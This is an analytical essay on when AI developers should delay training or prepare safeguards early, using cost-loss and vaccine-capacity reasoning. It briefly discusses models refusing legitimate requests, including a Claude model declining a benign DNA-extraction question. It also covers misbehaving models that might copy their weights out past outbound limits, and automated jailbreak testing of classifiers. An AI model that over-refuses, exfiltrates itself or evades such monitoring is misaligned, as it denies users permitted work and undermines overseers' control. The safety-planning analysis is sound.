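In the worked example with a 4.7-month doubling time, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) would give the six-month safeguard 1.8 months to spare instead of 0.4. The 30-month facility would be 22.2 months late instead of 23.6. If the capability doubled every three months, the six-month safeguard would be 1.6 months late even with the delay.

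The true gain is probably smaller, because Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research. Amodei expects this work to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", so the next model may be trained with better methods than it would have been in November. The extra weeks of security work are still useful, but the model they protect may also be more capable.

A delay of fixed length holds back more progress when AI advances faster. According to Ortutay, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. But it still gives builders only six more weeks, and a secure facility takes years to build.

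Alignment is even harder to schedule. It was one of the two reasons for Anthropic's pre-training delay and the main reason OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how long it takes to make a model honest. Jain described the work as a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up whenever a task becomes difficult. Correcting one fault may make the other worse, so a developer can't know in advance when such a delay should end.

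### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of ability, and they used that time well.

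By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to align and protect their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He calls a halt to training "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose AI's benefits, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

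His strategy also depends on Anthropic staying near the front. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The six-week delay is much shorter than the year Amodei thinks would make the difference. Anthropic would probably lose its place if it delayed a year by itself, since he says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is therefore asking for laws that would slow every US developer. These would include a wait of 60 to 90 days, instead of Anthropic's 14, before a much more capable model can help build its successors.

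Sunil reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported Amodei's September proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was among those who dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown. Such a plan is much weaker if a company with Meta's resources refuses to join.

Other critics think the plan requires too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the public gets a bad deal. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei answers that the example then has less influence, but he does not estimate how much less.

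David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who advocates a pause, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not reassure him. He told Al Jazeera that researchers have only unreliable rules of thumb for predicting and preventing misbehaviour. If he is right, a few more weeks of testing may make a model look safer without showing that it is safe. Amodei could reply that this is a reason to gain more time for research. The two men disagree about whether the research can succeed while companies keep training stronger models.

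Some readers doubt that Anthropic's delay is a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asks whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, to alignment, security and safeguards. This is better evidence of a real sacrifice, because those people can't improve the next model's abilities in the meantime. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, so they may be able to check how it uses the time.

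### Whether to promise a pause in advance

Anthropic chose this delay when it had to decide. Its earlier safety policy went further, committing the company to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. Karnofsky's original scheme of if-then commitments relied on that kind of promise, but in February 2026 he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

He worried that if one company stopped, its competitors would continue, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the dangerous capability might appear only slightly later. While the evidence was still in the grey zone, the company would also be certain to lose a lot for a benefit that nobody could demonstrate.

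RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the first part of this argument with numbers. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival continues, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

This assumes that stopping has no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that stopping has a probability q of starting a general slowdown, in which things go well 90 percent of the time. The chance that things go well after stopping is then 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q), which is higher than 80 percent only if q is more than two thirds. Few people would expect one company to have that much influence.

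Stopping is easier to justify if the careful company is only slightly safer than its rivals. If the rival's chance of success is 75 percent instead of 60, stopping is the better choice once q exceeds one third. Mowshowitz's low opinion of Anthropic's standards therefore matters to the argument, because someone who thinks all the leading companies are about equally dangerous will expect little harm from one of them stopping. All these probabilities are guesses, and the people who run a company have an obvious reason to think theirs is the careful one.

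A promise to pause can also be useful even if the pause never happens, because it leads managers to hire security staff earlier, as Painter observed. Without a promise, managers can expect the company to find some excuse to continue, so they have less reason to start the slow work early. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with getting Anthropic's classifiers built. His objection is strongest for safeguards that the company can't finish in time however early its managers start, such as protection against the most capable states.

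Critics can also point to the pauses that companies have since made on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their delays put them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but they delayed anyway. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced that pre-training would start later. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, so this is weak evidence about the delay, but investors did not treat six weeks as a disaster. These cases show that a company can withstand a short delay, but they are little evidence about an open-ended one, which is what Karnofsky feared.

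A company needs stronger evidence to justify a longer pause. A suspicion can justify a few weeks of extra testing, because the company can resume if the suspicion proves wrong. Halting its whole business for years would need much stronger grounds. A company could therefore promise to pause briefly as soon as it can no longer rule out danger, then decide whether to extend the pause based on what it learns. This would partly answer Karnofsky's objection about disputed evidence, but it wouldn't stop competitors from continuing.

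To solve that problem, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose binding the competitors through an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while leaving current safe applications available. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. Such an agreement could gain years instead of weeks, but it would take time to negotiate, and until it was in force each company would face the same choice as before.

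### When waiting can replace an early start

A delay makes up for a late start only if someone builds the safeguard during it. A company that postpones a release but keeps its engineers on the next model gains little, since it will face the same shortage of safeguards with a stronger model. Anthropic moved staff to the safeguards during its delays, which slows the capability work and may shorten the lead time. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would focus on making later models safer, and it expects those models to be stronger still.

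A delay gains the public time only until a less careful competitor catches up. If a company waits D months and such a competitor is G months behind, the public gains the smaller of D and G before somebody offers the capability without good protection. Suppose a classifier needs six more months and the competitor is three months behind. Waiting through the last three months still prevents misuse of the company's own model, but criminals can use the competitor's.

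The limited release of Mythos Preview partly met this condition. The first open-weight model with comparable skill at building exploits arrived about five months later, which gave defenders time to prepare, and Anthropic finished its cyber classifiers well before then. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in AISI's attack tests that spring, and OpenAI released it with safeguards that AISI's experts defeated in six hours. The limited release may therefore have delayed skilled attackers by much less than five months.

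A developer should move ahead with a model only when the safeguard works. In July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after taking the compromised software store offline, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI set a better rule for its September pause, saying it would not resume until it had verified the repair and done further red-teaming. Anthropic's January start combines the two approaches, because it has a planned date that the company can move.

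Amodei prefers a rule of this kind for the whole industry. He has suggested slowing development either by limiting the computing power companies use for research or by blocking training and deployment until safeguards improve. Under the second option, a developer that finishes its safeguards sooner can move ahead sooner. Johnson reports that Amodei told readers he was more enthusiastic about this option because it rewards companies for building safer technology.

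For now, the company itself usually judges whether its safeguards are ready. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, criticized this arrangement in the case of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had chosen caution, but the next company might not. Outside evaluators can help if they see the evidence before the decision and can publish what they find.

Even a well-run delay is too short for the slowest safeguards. A company would have to wait nearly two years to cover the lead time of the facility in the worked example, with its US rivals a few months behind. Amodei estimates that US models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so even a pause by every US company might be too short.

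## The cost of preparing for capabilities that never appear

Developers have to begin work on some of the slowest safeguards before anyone knows whether the dangerous capability will appear, because holding back a model can't make up for starting years late. Some of that work will turn out to be unnecessary. Starting early can still be sensible, depending on what the work costs, how likely the capability is and how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

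### What early preparation costs

| Cost | Size | When it begins | What remains if the capability never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and chips | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities | Construction | Data centres that can run ordinary models |
| Extra computing for classifiers | About a quarter of the cost of running a model in 2025, under 1 percent in 2026 | Activation | Nothing |
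| Refused legitimate requests | Under 5 percent of sessions with Claude Fable 5 at launch | Activation | Nothing |
| Slower research | No published figure | Activation | Nothing |
| Skilled staff | Salaries, and the other work they would have done | First day of the project | Tools and experience |

The construction figure comes from Nevo and covers whole facilities. Some of that money would presumably go towards things any large data centre needs, so the security alone should cost less.

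For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe cuts the cost of classifiers from roughly $240 million a year to less than $10 million.

The burden of refusals is harder to measure because it falls mostly on users. The refusal rate also depends on what people ask. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the company's main index to a weaker model, a higher rate than Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions.

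bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example from research. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like substance helps remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered for between 4 cents and 99 cents per attempt, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their answers at 60 to 85 percent. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent. This was a single question, which Quick both wrote and graded. Still, it suggests that a refusal may achieve little when other models will answer. The two researchers could easily go elsewhere, and so could someone with worse intentions.

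Staff time may be the scarcest resource. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that safety-minded employees often do much of the work such policies create, which can take them away from more important problems. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect many small improvements to its general security. When it tried to plan for the next level of protection, one option was to attempt ambitious projects that "would probably just waste a lot of resources and energy." He adds that employees who consider a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

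Most refusals and research restrictions begin only when a developer turns on a safeguard. A company can build and test a classifier, then leave it off until a model needs it. Being ready is therefore often much less burdensome than operating under full protection.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the capability appears, D the damage it would do without the safeguard, q the share of that damage the safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. Without preparation, the expected loss is pD. With preparation, the developer pays C and the expected loss falls to p(1 − q)D. Preparing is cheaper on average when:

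p × q × D > C

The break-even probability is therefore C/(qD). Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent a fifth of the $10 billion in damage that a capability would otherwise cause. It would save $2 billion if the capability appeared, so it is worth building if the probability of that is above 2.5 percent.

The other rows of this table change one or more of these illustrative numbers.

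| Case | C | q | D | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 million | 0.2 | $10 billion | 2.5% |
| Less effective safeguard | $50 million | 0.05 | $10 billion | 10% |
| Smaller danger | $50 million | 0.2 | $1 billion | 25% |
| Secure facility, much larger danger | $30 billion | 0.2 | $1 trillion | 15% |

Weather forecasters use the same reasoning, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes their "cost-loss model", in which someone who can pay C to avoid a loss of L should act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. If acting prevents only part of the loss, that part replaces L, which gives the formula above.

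Richardson collects ratios from practice: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards. A road authority that follows the rule will therefore send out its lorries even when the chance of ice is only slightly above one in eight, and most of those trips will be unnecessary. At a break-even probability of 2.5 percent, a planner could prepare unnecessarily 39 times out of 40 and still lose nothing on average.

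A weather forecaster makes such decisions every day, so gains and losses can even out over time, but a developer may face only one decision about a given capability. A developer that could not bear the loss may reasonably act at a lower probability than C/L. Richardson calls such a decision-maker risk-averse and thinks most people probably are.

The rule's result depends on whose losses D includes. If a company would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion, its break-even probability is 25 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Between those two probabilities, the company saves money by not building the safeguard, even though the public would gain from it.

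### The value of waiting

The rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but a developer can also wait and learn more. Economists treat the ability to wait like a financial option, which is a right to buy something later without an obligation to. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), the standard book on the subject, argues that an investor who spends money that can't be recovered gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count the value of that chance as part of the investment's cost.

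*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises raises the expected profit to $386, because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money.

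McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions it is best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. That rule would raise the break-even probability for the $50 million safeguard from 2.5 to 5 percent.

But the widget firm in Pindyck's example can build its factory instantly, so waiting costs it only a year's income. An AI developer that waits to build a safeguard may finish it after the damage has happened. Pindyck notes that the option to wait matters less when there is less time to delay or when delay is expensive.

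He also describes a model that supports the opposite conclusion. A project that takes longer to build needs a higher expected payoff to be worth starting, because more can change before it is finished. This is a fair argument against rushing into a 30-month secure facility. The argument is weaker if the facility would lose most of its value by opening late, which the model does not assume.

Some early spending makes sense even if the whole project looks like a bad investment. Pindyck varies his example by supposing that the factory costs $1,200 and that the firm must build it this year or never. Building it without further information would lose $100 on average. But the firm can first pay $50 for research that reveals next year's price. If the price will rise, the firm builds the factory and earns $400 before subtracting the cost of the research. Otherwise it doesn't build. The price has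 an even chance of rising, so the expected profit is $200 minus the $50 for research, or $150.

### Building in stages

The same approach can justify a safeguard that fails the simple test. If the capability in the original example had only a 1 percent chance of appearing, the safeguard would prevent an expected $20 million of damage but cost $50 million.

Now suppose the developer can spend $5 million on design and preparation, and the other $45 million only after a warning that the capability is near. A warning always comes before the capability appears, but one also occurs in 4 percent of the cases in which it never does. In 10,000 such situations, the capability would appear in 100, all with a warning, and 396 of the other 9,900 would produce a false warning. The developer would therefore spend the $45 million in 496 cases, or 4.96 percent.

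The expected cost is $5 million + 0.0496 × $45 million, or about $7.2 million. If the second stage always finishes in time, the expected benefit is still $20 million, so the safeguard is now worth preparing. The break-even probability falls from 2.5 percent to about 0.35 percent.

False warnings make little difference. The plan would still break even if they occurred in almost a third of the cases in which the capability never appears. Timing matters more. The second stage may finish too late to prevent any damage, and the plan breaks even only if that stage finishes in time in at least 36 percent of the cases in which the capability appears.

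Staging therefore works best when the slow steps cost little and the steps that cost a lot or burden users are quick. It suits classifiers fairly well, because a developer can write the rules and build the training tools early, then turn the classifiers on and accept the refusals they cause only when a model needs the protection. It suits secure buildings poorly, because construction is both slow and expensive. In the invented schedule for the 30-month facility, finishing all the designs and permits in advance would still leave 21 months of construction and 3 months of testing. A warning at a quarter of the danger level gives only 9.4 months if the capability doubles every 4.7 months. To be ready in time, the developer would have to move much of the construction into the first stage, which would make that stage expensive too.

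Nevo's plan to build small pilot facilities before full-scale ones is a compromise. Each stage would reveal problems before the next, larger payment, but the decision to build full-scale facilities would still have to come before there is proof that a model needs them.

### Vaccine factories built before trial results

Governments made a similar bet during the Covid-19 pandemic. Manufacturers normally wait for a vaccine to pass its trials before building the capacity to mass-produce it. In 2020, governments and companies built some of that capacity while the trials were still running, which is known as building "at risk".

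Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) explain the gain from building at risk with a simple example in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*. Suppose vaccine trials take three months and building the factory takes another three. Building the factory during the trials makes the vaccine available three months sooner, which is worth $3 trillion if the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month. In the timing formula for AI safeguards, building at risk removes the months spent waiting for confirmation.

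An analysis from August 2020 gave even the most promising Covid-19 vaccines less than a 29 percent chance of success each. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent $18 billion on six of them. A spokesperson for the agency funding the work told Quartz that this was "a business risk, but it’s a risk we believe American taxpayers expect."

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, estimated what the early capacity was worth to the United States.

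| Capacity built at risk | Expected end of US vaccination | Benefit compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | None |
| Actual amount | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| Amount they recommended | March 2021 | $557 billion |

These were forecasts from early 2021, but the benefit is so much larger than the $18 billion that a large error would not change the conclusion.

Vaccine manufacturers had too little reason to risk building capacity on their own. Athey and colleagues estimate that the capacity to make one more course of vaccine a year was worth about $6,200 to society. Manufacturers received between $6 and $40 per course, and the price was the same whether they delivered early or late. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend that buyers pay most of the cost of new capacity, whether or not the vaccine works. They recommend that the company pay a smaller share, so that firms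 with no realistic chance of success don't apply.

In one version of this scheme, the government covers 85 percent of the cost. If it did the same for the $50 million safeguard, the developer would pay $7.5 million. A company that bears a tenth of the damage would then break even at a probability of 3.75 percent instead of 25 percent, much closer to the 2.5 percent at which the safeguard is worthwhile for society.

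The vaccine precedent is weaker in one important way, because the pandemic had already begun and governments knew that the threat was real and roughly what each month cost. They didn't know whether the vaccines would work. An AI developer doesn't know whether its safeguards will work or whether the threat will ever arrive. Building spare vaccine capacity before the next pandemic would be a closer comparison. Athey and colleagues recommend this, partly because it costs less than investing during a crisis.

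### Nobody knows the probability

Richardson's rule assumes reliable probabilities. A weather forecaster can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and correct any bias, but nobody can do this for an AI capability that has never existed. Even Ahuja and colleagues, who had historical failure rates for each stage of vaccine testing, may have been far off in their estimates. Several vaccines succeeded, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the odds of success.

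A planner, however, only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. Suppose informed people put p anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent. They would disagree about spending $50 million at once, because the break-even point of 2.5 percent lies inside that range. They could all support the staged plan, which breaks even at 0.35 percent. The staged plan's break-even point depends on the quality of the warning, which is also uncertain, but tests on successive models can provide some evidence about it.

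The rule does not help much with the largest projects. If a secure facility is worth building only when the capability has at least a 15 percent chance of appearing, and estimates of that chance run from 1 to 50 percent, the rule mainly shows what people disagree about.

### A large enough disaster can justify anything

If D is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the $50 million safeguard is worth building at a probability of 1 in 40,000. Someone who imagines a terrible enough outcome can use the rule to defend almost any expense.

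Part of the reply is that q must be the additional damage that the new spending prevents, which usually shrinks as spending grows. In the vaccine calculations, the first vaccine in the best portfolio had a 28.8 percent chance of success. Adding a fifth raised the chance of at least one success by 5 percentage points, and adding a twentieth raised it by only 0.2 points. With trillions of dollars at stake, the analysis recommended supporting 27 of the 142 vaccines then in development.

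A large D is also no reason to prefer one safeguard over another. If two safeguards protect against the same disaster, p and D are the same for both, and the better choice is the one with more protection per dollar, q/C. Karnofsky applies a similar standard when he asks for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain."

Neither reply limits the total budget. A planner can count only threats supported by some evidence, such as measured progress towards the capability. This excludes invented dangers, but also any real one that gives no measurable sign before it appears.

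### Preparing for the wrong threat

A developer may correctly foresee a danger and still build the wrong protection. If the safeguard has only a 50 percent chance of fitting the threat that arrives, q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the break-even probability doubles to 5 percent. Karnofsky raises this doubt about Anthropic's classifiers. He asks whether strong protection on a few subjects is better than moderate protection on many, but does not claim to know the answer.

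Building in stages helps because the developer can change its plans before spending the larger sum. Choosing safeguards that would fail for different reasons also helps. In the vaccine analysis, the third choice was an mRNA vaccine with a 21.6 percent chance of success, ahead of another vaccine with a 28.8 percent chance. The vaccine with the higher chance used the same technology as one already chosen, so a single flaw could have ruined both. A developer with a good classifier may gain more from better monitoring of accounts than from a second classifier trained on the same examples.

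### Fixed costs favour large companies

A $50 million safeguard costs 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half for one that takes in $100 million. A rule that requires early preparation could therefore drive out small developers and leave only a few large ones, which might welcome the rule for that reason.

Sharing the cost of safeguards is a better solution than exempting small companies. An exemption would be hard to defend if their models were equally dangerous, because D depends on what the model can do, not on the developer's revenue. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the secure facilities and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Small developers could then use a secure site without building one, if the operators gave them access on fair terms. Public money could also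 pay part of the cost of other safeguards, as it did for vaccine factories.

Cost sharing can't remove the whole disadvantage. A small company still needs people who can install and maintain the safeguards, and it may have to take those people from the team that builds its models.

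## Safeguards that pay off whichever capability appears

A developer that can't tell which dangerous capability will arrive first can begin with safeguards that are worth having in any case. Planners who prepare coasts and cities for climate change similarly don't know exactly how high the sea will be at a given harbour in fifty years. They have developed ways to sort their options by how much they would regret each if the forecast proved wrong.

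### No-regret, low-regret and robust choices

The benefits of a no-regret measure outweigh its costs in every plausible future, according to Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures*. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* defines it more simply, as a measure that brings benefits even if the climate does not change. CDKN's *No and low regrets investment options for climate resilience* mentions water efficiency, which saves water today and becomes more valuable if droughts get worse.

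A low-regret measure may prove unnecessary, but it costs so little that this hardly matters. *Degrees of Change*, a report on climate change in Canada, makes this distinction. It also recommends choices that planners can reverse, because where they put a large building can limit their options for decades.

Robust choices come from a different tradition, which began at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper, two of its founders, look for actions that would do "a reasonable job" compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. Lempert, Popper and colleagues explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013) that analysts use computer models to see how a plan performs in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, instead of designing it for the most likely one. Unlike a no-regret measure, a robust plan may waste money in some of these futures.

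This affects the choice of trigger for the six-month safeguard in the worked example. A trigger at a quarter of the danger level was early enough under the middle estimate, and a trigger at an eighth was early enough in nearly every case. A planner who wanted a robust plan would therefore choose an eighth. One who trusted the middle estimate would choose a quarter, because fewer projects would be started unnecessarily.

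### Testing a safeguard against five futures

To apply the no-regret test to AI, a planner can list the main possibilities and ask whether a safeguard's benefits would outweigh its costs in each, including benefits and costs to the public. Five possibilities are enough for a first attempt: customers misuse a model for biology, customers misuse it for hacking, a state tries to steal the weights, the models themselves misbehave, or none of these happens.

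The last possibility is the hardest test for a safeguard, though criminals would still break into companies, steal customers' access keys and commit fraud. A safeguard that is worth having against these everyday problems will normally be worth having in the other four futures too, because the same problems continue when a new threat appears.

The entries in this table are judgements. "Depends" means that the safeguard would help, but perhaps not enough to cover its cost.

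| Safeguard | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Theft by a state | Misbehaving models | None of these | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security maintenance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No-regret |
| Core response staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No-regret |
| Log retention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Low-regret |
| Outbound data limits on an internal model | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Low-regret |
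| Biology-only classifier | Yes | No | No | No | No | Low-regret if narrow, specific if broad |
| Shielded facility | No | No | Yes | No | No | Specific |

**Ordinary security maintenance** means installing updates, keeping track of software and removing access that people don't need. Any company with customer data needs it. It won't stop a determined state, but it makes the simplest attacks harder. Much of what Anthropic planned in October 2024 for its stronger security standard was ordinary maintenance, including automatic updates, a software inventory and central storage of security logs (Anthropic, 2026).

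A core team of **response staff** is useful whichever capability appears, because every large company has to deal with break-ins and stolen accounts. Each additional analyst adds less, so the right size beyond that core depends on the threat. Automation may lower the cost. Anthropic wants a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

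**Log retention** covers both a developer's own systems and its customers' conversations. Logs of the developer's systems help with theft, misbehaving models and ordinary break-ins, and would be worth keeping whichever capability appears. Logs of customers' conversations are more contentious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began to keep data for 30 days when it launched Claude Fable 5, to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

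Anthropic's solution, designed with more than 100 customers, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's staff can review the warnings. This reduces the loss of privacy, but customers pay for the storage and have to do the reviews.

**Outbound data limits**, which slow a thief copying the weights, impose little burden on a model that only employees use. They help against misuse only if the attacker would otherwise steal the model. They could stop a misbehaving model from copying its weights elsewhere, but not from sending a short message. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls Anthropic's limits "a pretty good bet" and adds that there is room for debate. He thinks the company probably met the less demanding reading of its 2025 security standard even without them.

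**A biology-only classifier** does not stop people from using a model for hacking, and a thief can run a stolen model without it. If nobody ever tried to misuse the model for biology, the loss would depend on how much the classifier blocked. It would be small with the narrow classifiers that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 1 harmless query in 2,000 and, by the company's estimate, added roughly 1 percent to the computation. The classifier that Fable 5 had at launch blocked almost all biology questions, so it would have been a considerable waste if there had been no real danger.

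A shielded facility is worth its cost only if a capable state is likely to try to steal the weights and the loss would be very large. Terrorist groups and criminals will not reconstruct a model from faint radio signals. An isolated network would help contain a misbehaving model, but a developer can disconnect a network without building shielded walls around it.

Another company might get different results. Outbound limits are much less attractive for a model with a million simultaneous users, and a start-up with ten employees may have to share a response team with other firms.

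### Benefits outside the original purpose

Some safeguards have already helped with problems they were not built for. Anthropic says its work on limits on outbound traffic also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks in general. The company gave no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The effect is plausible, because engineers can notice unusual traffic more easily once they know what normal traffic looks like.

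Another example is Anthropic's prototype for checking whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which the company built because a sophisticated attacker might secretly alter a model after training. While developing it, the company began to digitally sign all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signatures have so far exposed one extremely rare fault, which was harmless and not caused by an attacker. That fault alone would not justify the project, but it shows that the signatures can also catch accidental errors.

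Even paperwork can have such effects. Before Anthropic activated its stronger protections in 2025, its staff had to write a report explaining why those protections met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place revealed the biggest weaknesses. Later, when someone proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

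A useful safeguard can still take staff away from a better one, as Karnofsky fears happened when Anthropic prioritized protecting model weights over routine security. Planners who apply the no-regret test will miss this problem if they count only money. They should also count the most valuable other work the same engineers could do.

Anthropic has since changed its priorities. In May 2026 it postponed a prototype of its work under extreme security from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could speed up a long list of general improvements. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company expected the general work to make it safer than the original order would have. The company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built the prototype, though with little work on physical security, and planned to run some finished models in isolated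 environments soon.

This was probably a sensible choice for a company with many known weaknesses. But the work it delayed by four and a half months was the kind with the longest lead times. A company that always does the no-regret work first may never reach the slow projects, because there are always more small improvements to make.

### A general platform and its specific content

Much of the work behind a misuse classifier is useful whichever threat appears. A developer can write the software that generates training examples, trains the classifier and connects it to the company's products before it knows what the threat will be. It can also set up the procedures for testing, monitoring and exemptions in advance, then add the rules about what to block once it knows the threat.

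Sharma and colleagues made this flexibility one of their three design requirements and demonstrated it by writing new rules for their chemical weapons classifiers. They also noted that developers can train other kinds of safeguards on the same examples. They expected the method to work for misaligned models too, but tested it only for weapons.

OpenAI has separated the two parts further. An ordinary classifier learns the rules only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so it has to be retrained when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the written rules as input along with the text to be judged and reasons about them before giving a verdict, so its operator can change the rules without retraining it. Five months after the release, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added a set of rules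 for protecting teenagers, written as instructions for the existing model.

OpenAI found that this flexible approach can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples, especially on complex risks. Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16 percent of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. A developer could use such a system for the first weeks of a new threat while training a classifier that is more accurate and needs less computing power.

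Testing tools are also part of the platform. Anthropic built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders in its bounty programme, using 8 questions and 3 generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks to months. Anthropic has reported this comparison only for biology, so the system may need more work before it does as well on another subject.

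The content is much harder to prepare early. For its cyber classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, breaking into a system to test it | Block until the company can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
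| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Some of these boundaries depend on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, while letting it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. Nobody could have written that rule precisely a year earlier, and it needs revision whenever a competitor's model improves. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been dangerous, but the same jailbreak would not matter today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

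The platform passes the no-regret test for a company with a large public service, because the company has to deal with fraud and conversations about self-harm even if no dangerous capability appears. A company that serves only a few vetted customers would get less from the platform and might regret the expense.

Building the platform early can save months. Suppose four of the six months in the worked example are spent on the platform and two on the rules. If the platform already exists and the capability doubles every 4.7 months, the developer has 4.4 months to spare instead of 0.4. The developer would save less time if the new threat needed a different platform, or if attackers forced a redesign, as they did with Anthropic's first output classifiers.

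### Whether developers would adopt these measures anyway

A sceptic can argue that no-regret safeguards hardly need a name or a policy. If a measure is always worthwhile, companies will adopt it out of self-interest. The worst threats call for measures that are not always worthwhile, so a list of no-regret safeguards leaves out the ones that matter most.

Companies skip worthwhile safeguards, partly because they don't receive all the benefits. Suppose keeping better logs costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents $60 million of damage, only $15 million of which would have fallen on the developer. Society would gain $40 million, but the developer would lose $5 million.

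Competition makes this worse, because a bank that objects to log retention can buy from a rival that keeps no logs. Anthropic had written that offering zero retention to all its customers would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. Yet it agreed to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the new storage arrangement was ready. If every developer kept logs, none would lose customers to a rival over log retention.

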